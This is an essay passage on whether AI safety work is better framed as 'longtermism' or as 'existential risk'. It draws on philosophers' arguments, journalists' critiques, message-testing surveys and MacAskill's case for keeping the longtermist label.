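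Greaves and Tarsney separate two views that are both called "longtermism". Minimal longtermism is the view that, for the sake of the far future, donors, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put much more into reducing existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that far-future effects matter most in nearly every decision, and that both claims would stay true for decades even if more than half of world GDP went to improving the far future.

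If the minimal view is the whole truth, Greaves and Tarsney write, it would be "equally true and more informative" to say that what matters most is our effect on technological risks. A student told to protect the far future might take up AI safety or plant an oak wood. Greaves and Tarsney also worry that the broad term makes hopeless projects look good by grouping them with very valuable ones.

So the word is useful only if there are other good ways to improve the far future. They examine five candidates.

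| Candidate | Main difficulty | Greaves and Tarsney's view |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing technological risk indirectly, through education, forecasting, health systems or peace between great powers | Governments and charities already spend heavily on many of these | Strong case for some, such as forecasting and health systems in poor countries |
| Investing money for altruists to spend much later | Governments could seize the fund, or its managers could misuse it | Very plausibly worthwhile, since few people do it |
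| Speeding up economic growth | Welfare and population may level off, so growth only brings the plateau sooner | Unconvinced |
| Settling space | Making settlement likelier may matter more than making it faster | Very likely belongs on the list |
| Improving moral values and institutions | Huge numbers of people already try, and nothing clearly makes the improvements last | Very uncertain |

They conclude that most projects with a fairly robust case for benefiting the far future reduce technological risk, though in many different ways. The most likely exceptions are investing for later and settling space, neither of which is AI safety work.

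The row on values and institutions matters more for AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make permanent institutions possible for the first time. If they are right, people who work on AI can also affect the far future by influencing who controls the systems and what values those systems enforce. "Existential risk" covers the part of this work that aims to prevent a permanent tyranny, which may be as bad as extinction, but not the part that aims to prevent a permanent regime that makes the future 5% worse, which a longtermist would also care about a great deal.

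A reader of Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* pointed out another difference. Longtermists want existential risk to fall and stay low, because otherwise the long future they hope for probably won't happen. Someone worried about her own lifetime only needs the risk to be low until she dies. Both would fund research to make the next AI system safe, but only the longtermist has much reason to build institutions that will still control AI in 2150.

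How far "longtermist" describes a general moral outlook also depends on how much money could usefully be spent on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model that assumes logarithmic returns, as Todd did, and starts with the world spending $1 billion a year on existential risk, or 0.001% of its GDP. If another dollar spent this way now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%. They have met longtermists who hold each of these views. Acting on the first would add an item to the budget, while acting on the second would mean reorganising society.

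The word "longtermist" adds little when applied to research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. It is more informative about people who want to prevent lock-in, or who would accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, because these choices depend on how much they value the far future.

### Whether it misleads about the date

Longtermists care about what happens after a hundred years, so someone who hears AI safety called a longtermist cause may conclude that the danger is a century away. In the 2022 debate, one AI safety researcher told other readers that this was wrong. Claire Zabel led an Open Philanthropy team that recruited people to work on existential risk. In *EA and Longtermism* (2023), she similarly writes that "longtermism" brings to mind sustainability and "far-off concerns", which is misleading for people who expect transformative technology soon.

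In his Slow Boring column *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias concluded that it had been confusing to present the AI worriers' message, as he had, as a philosophical claim about time. They claim that current research may well cause human extinction within 20 to 40 years, which is very controversial but is a claim about facts. If it is true, he writes, AI will probably take over "before your new roof needs to be replaced", and anyone who cares about her family, her town or even fish has a reason to stop it.

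Yglesias imagines a bednet researcher who discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. She would need to persuade people that the parasite was real, but they would not need to share the worldview that led her to study bednets.

The comparison works well for deciding whether to worry, but less well for deciding how much to spend. Yglesias knew that Lifland had found the case for putting AI first much weaker if future people aren't counted. He answered that for most people the choice is "a little bit fake". He writes five columns a week, and repeating himself about AI in all of them would help nobody, so he writes about it occasionally. He also gives 10% of his subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund. That is sensible for a columnist, but a foundation with $100 million to give away does have to choose, and its choice may depend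 on whether it counts future people.

Some critics reject the idea of AI catastrophe because they consider it longtermist. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, define longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that a small change in the probability of extinction counts for more than building a hospital. This is close to strong longtermism. They object that, on this view, a 1% chance of affecting almost endless generations will outweigh any harm to people today, including violations of their human rights. They do accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world.

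This objection does not apply to an argument based only on people now alive. A 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people is an enormous danger, but it is finite, so other causes can still rank above AI safety. On the earlier estimates for present people, malaria nets do rank above it once enough money has gone into AI safety. Shulman and Thornley's argument about government spending doesn't depend on future generations either.

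Loi and colleagues have other objections that do not depend on the far future. They complain that the probabilities come from polls of experts about an unprecedented event, not from repeated trials, as with a coin toss. Ord's 10% is his own judgement rather than a poll result, but no repeated trials support it either, and this remains true if we count only present people. Loi and colleagues also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable when societies could decide whether to allow it. That is a fair criticism of some company leaders, but many people who fear AI, including Häggström, want societies to make that decision.

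AlgorithmWatch also argues that money and political attention go to imagined disasters instead of present harms such as discrimination, and that human rights abuses can themselves lead to catastrophe by weakening democracy and cooperation. Someone who counts only present people could accept that human rights abuses can lead to catastrophe and still fund both AI safety and work on present harms. A new label would therefore answer one of AlgorithmWatch's objections, but it would probably not win the group over, because the group mainly doubts that the danger is real enough to plan around.

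### Whether it puts people off

Zabel is mainly concerned with people who could work on AI safety but choose something else. She thinks many talented people find longtermism too abstract or too utilitarian, and that they would not need it if they believed the danger was large and near. She asks readers to imagine waking up without their memories and learning about the risks from AI. She thinks they would be unlikely to recruit people by first teaching them the philosophy of the far future.

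Zabel acknowledges, as evidence against her view, that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk came to it through effective altruism. When she wrote the first draft in 2022, she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI and biosecurity who had joined because of the existential risk message alone, though this was less true by 2023. But recruiters had spent most of the previous decade using the language of effective altruism, so we would expect most recruits to have come through it even if another approach worked better.

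There are people of the kind she has in mind. A researcher named Vanessa wrote in reply to Barnes that she does technical AI safety work and is not a longtermist. She saw the change of name as a way to include people like her, and she objected to calling it public relations.

Evidence about the general public comes from surveys. In a 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill cited message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. One of the three most popular messages urged people to prepare for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that people's children or grandchildren would quite possibly face some disaster, even if each threat was unlikely in any one year. The third was about ensuring a good future for our children's children and "the children of their children". Among names for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did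 better than "existential risk". AI came last when respondents were asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks.

MacAskill thought these results showed that longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular. One reader replied that two of the three messages were mostly about risk. David Moss of Rethink Priorities later told Barnes that his organisation had not designed the tests to compare the labels, and that nobody knew which would work better.

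Rethink Priorities then compared them in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, published in November 2024. In one study, about 2,100 American adults rated a set of names, a set of descriptions, or both together. The description of longtermism called it a key moral priority to influence a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". The description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and more people chose it as their least favourite than any other item.

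In the other study, about 1,200 British adults read names with descriptions and rated each from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal").

| Item | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

Rethink Priorities estimates that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism still scored above the middle of the scale, so the average person mildly liked it.

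The study compares ideas as well as words. Its description of longtermism presented an abstract moral claim about distant centuries, while its description of catastrophic risk listed familiar dangers. A description of longtermism that mentioned grandchildren might have done better. Americans who saw only the names also rated longtermism poorly, but many of them probably didn't know what it meant. Rethink Priorities calls the studies pilots and warns against relying on them too much.

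Rethink Priorities also had about 1,400 Americans rate milder and more controversial descriptions of the same causes. For AI, the milder description was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, and the more controversial one mentioned human extinction. Across the causes as a whole, people generally preferred the milder wording. Part of the appeal of "AI safety" may be that it doesn't bring extinction to mind.

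A later test gives more reason to doubt that frightening people is the best way to motivate them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The study did not test longtermist messages, which might have done even worse. But a campaigner who replaces "protect future generations" with "AI might kill you" may still have an unpopular message.

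They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death and find it hard to imagine an unprecedented disaster. That may be true of the public, but we can infer less from it about the few thousand people who might make a career of AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people already in the field seem unusual in being moved by such warnings.

### MacAskill's case for keeping it

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill proposed promoting both "longtermism" and "existential risk" and seeing which caught on, since it is very hard to guess how people will respond. People who like "We care about future generations", for instance, may dislike "We care about the unborn". Later evidence supports him on this. When Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of its results, the markets got four wrong.

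He still leaned towards longtermism, for reasons that had little to do with popularity. He thought people should promote their goals rather than their current means of reaching them, because the best means can change. A war might break out, a new technology might appear, or researchers might learn that AI will arrive much later than they thought. People who share the goal will then look for another way to reach it, unlike people who were told only about the means.

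His examples come from other movements. Telling people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow. Environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s, and many went on opposing it when the world needed clean electricity. A campaign about AI and jobs, which Trippenbach and colleagues' results would support, might go wrong in the same way, because voters who wanted to protect their jobs might be content with retraining schemes that did nothing to make AI safer.

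MacAskill also advised people to promote the idea they were least likely to abandon in the next ten years. For him, this was the modest version of longtermism. He was more confident in it than in the strong version, and the two recommended mostly the same actions. He accepted that someone else might be most confident that transformative AI was important and neglected.

One reader of Zabel's post argued that longtermists will take existential risk seriously for as long as it is a top priority, but people who care only about existential risk won't necessarily notice when something else becomes more important. Another suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply told people that some charities were very effective, they might have taken much longer to notice AI.

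Nanda was not persuaded. He replied that anyone who works on AI safety has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. He knew of very few people who accepted those arguments and then chose other work because they didn't care about future people. He also doubted that spreading concern for the distant future would matter much if the world became unrecognisable within 20 years. His argument has become stronger as the forecast dates have moved closer, because there is now less time in which people could keep the same goals but need a different way to pursue them.

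Barnes thought it somewhat deceptive to recruit people with one reason while privately acting on another. Another commenter thought the argument about present lives could be the deceptive one. A longtermist who warns that AI "might kill you and everyone you know", but who cares far less about disasters that leave a few survivors, is appealing to a concern that doesn't really guide her. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which advises donors, said that it chose "global catastrophic risks" to cover people with either motive, and would still recommend projects that made sense only for longtermists. The broader name seems honest enough if organisations are open about this.

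### What has happened since

MacAskill predicted three ways that promoting only existential risk reduction could go wrong. One was that people would neglect other ways to improve the future. The example that worried him most was humans solving the alignment problem and then using AI to lock in bad values, and he thought a large part of the future's expected value would be lost in this way.

Spending has stayed narrow, as he feared. In its *AI Program Update* (2025), Coefficient Giving renamed its programme on risks from advanced AI "Navigating Transformative AI", partly to show that its interests were broader, but said that the vast majority of the work it funds still aims to reduce catastrophic risk. But the change of label probably did not cause this narrowness. One commenter complained to Barnes in 2023 that longtermists themselves had concentrated on extinction and done little about other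 ways to improve the future. Still, much of the recent work on lock-in comes from people who think in longtermist terms, including MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, which gives his argument some support.

He also expected the message to create accelerationists. People who learned how important AI was, and who cared mainly about the present generation, might decide that AI's benefits outweighed a small risk. The arguments he expected have appeared in Barnett's case for faster progress and Bostrom's calculations for present people. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Barnes in 2023, also found it plausible that speeding AI up could be better for present people than making it safer. However, Bostrom was writing about existential risk long before 2022, so Alexander's pitch did not convert him, and these examples don't show how many newcomers have come to the same view.

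MacAskill's last worry was that AI progress would slow considerably within ten years. People who had joined out of fear for their own lives would then drift away, and those who had raised the alarm would lose credibility. So far the opposite has happened, and many forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner than Alexander's readers did. The ten years run until 2032, so a slowdown could still happen. Even small changes to forecasts attract attention, as when the Irish Examiner ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A delay of decades would be far more embarrassing, and anyone who had joined only to protect people now alive would lose most of their reason to work on AI safety.
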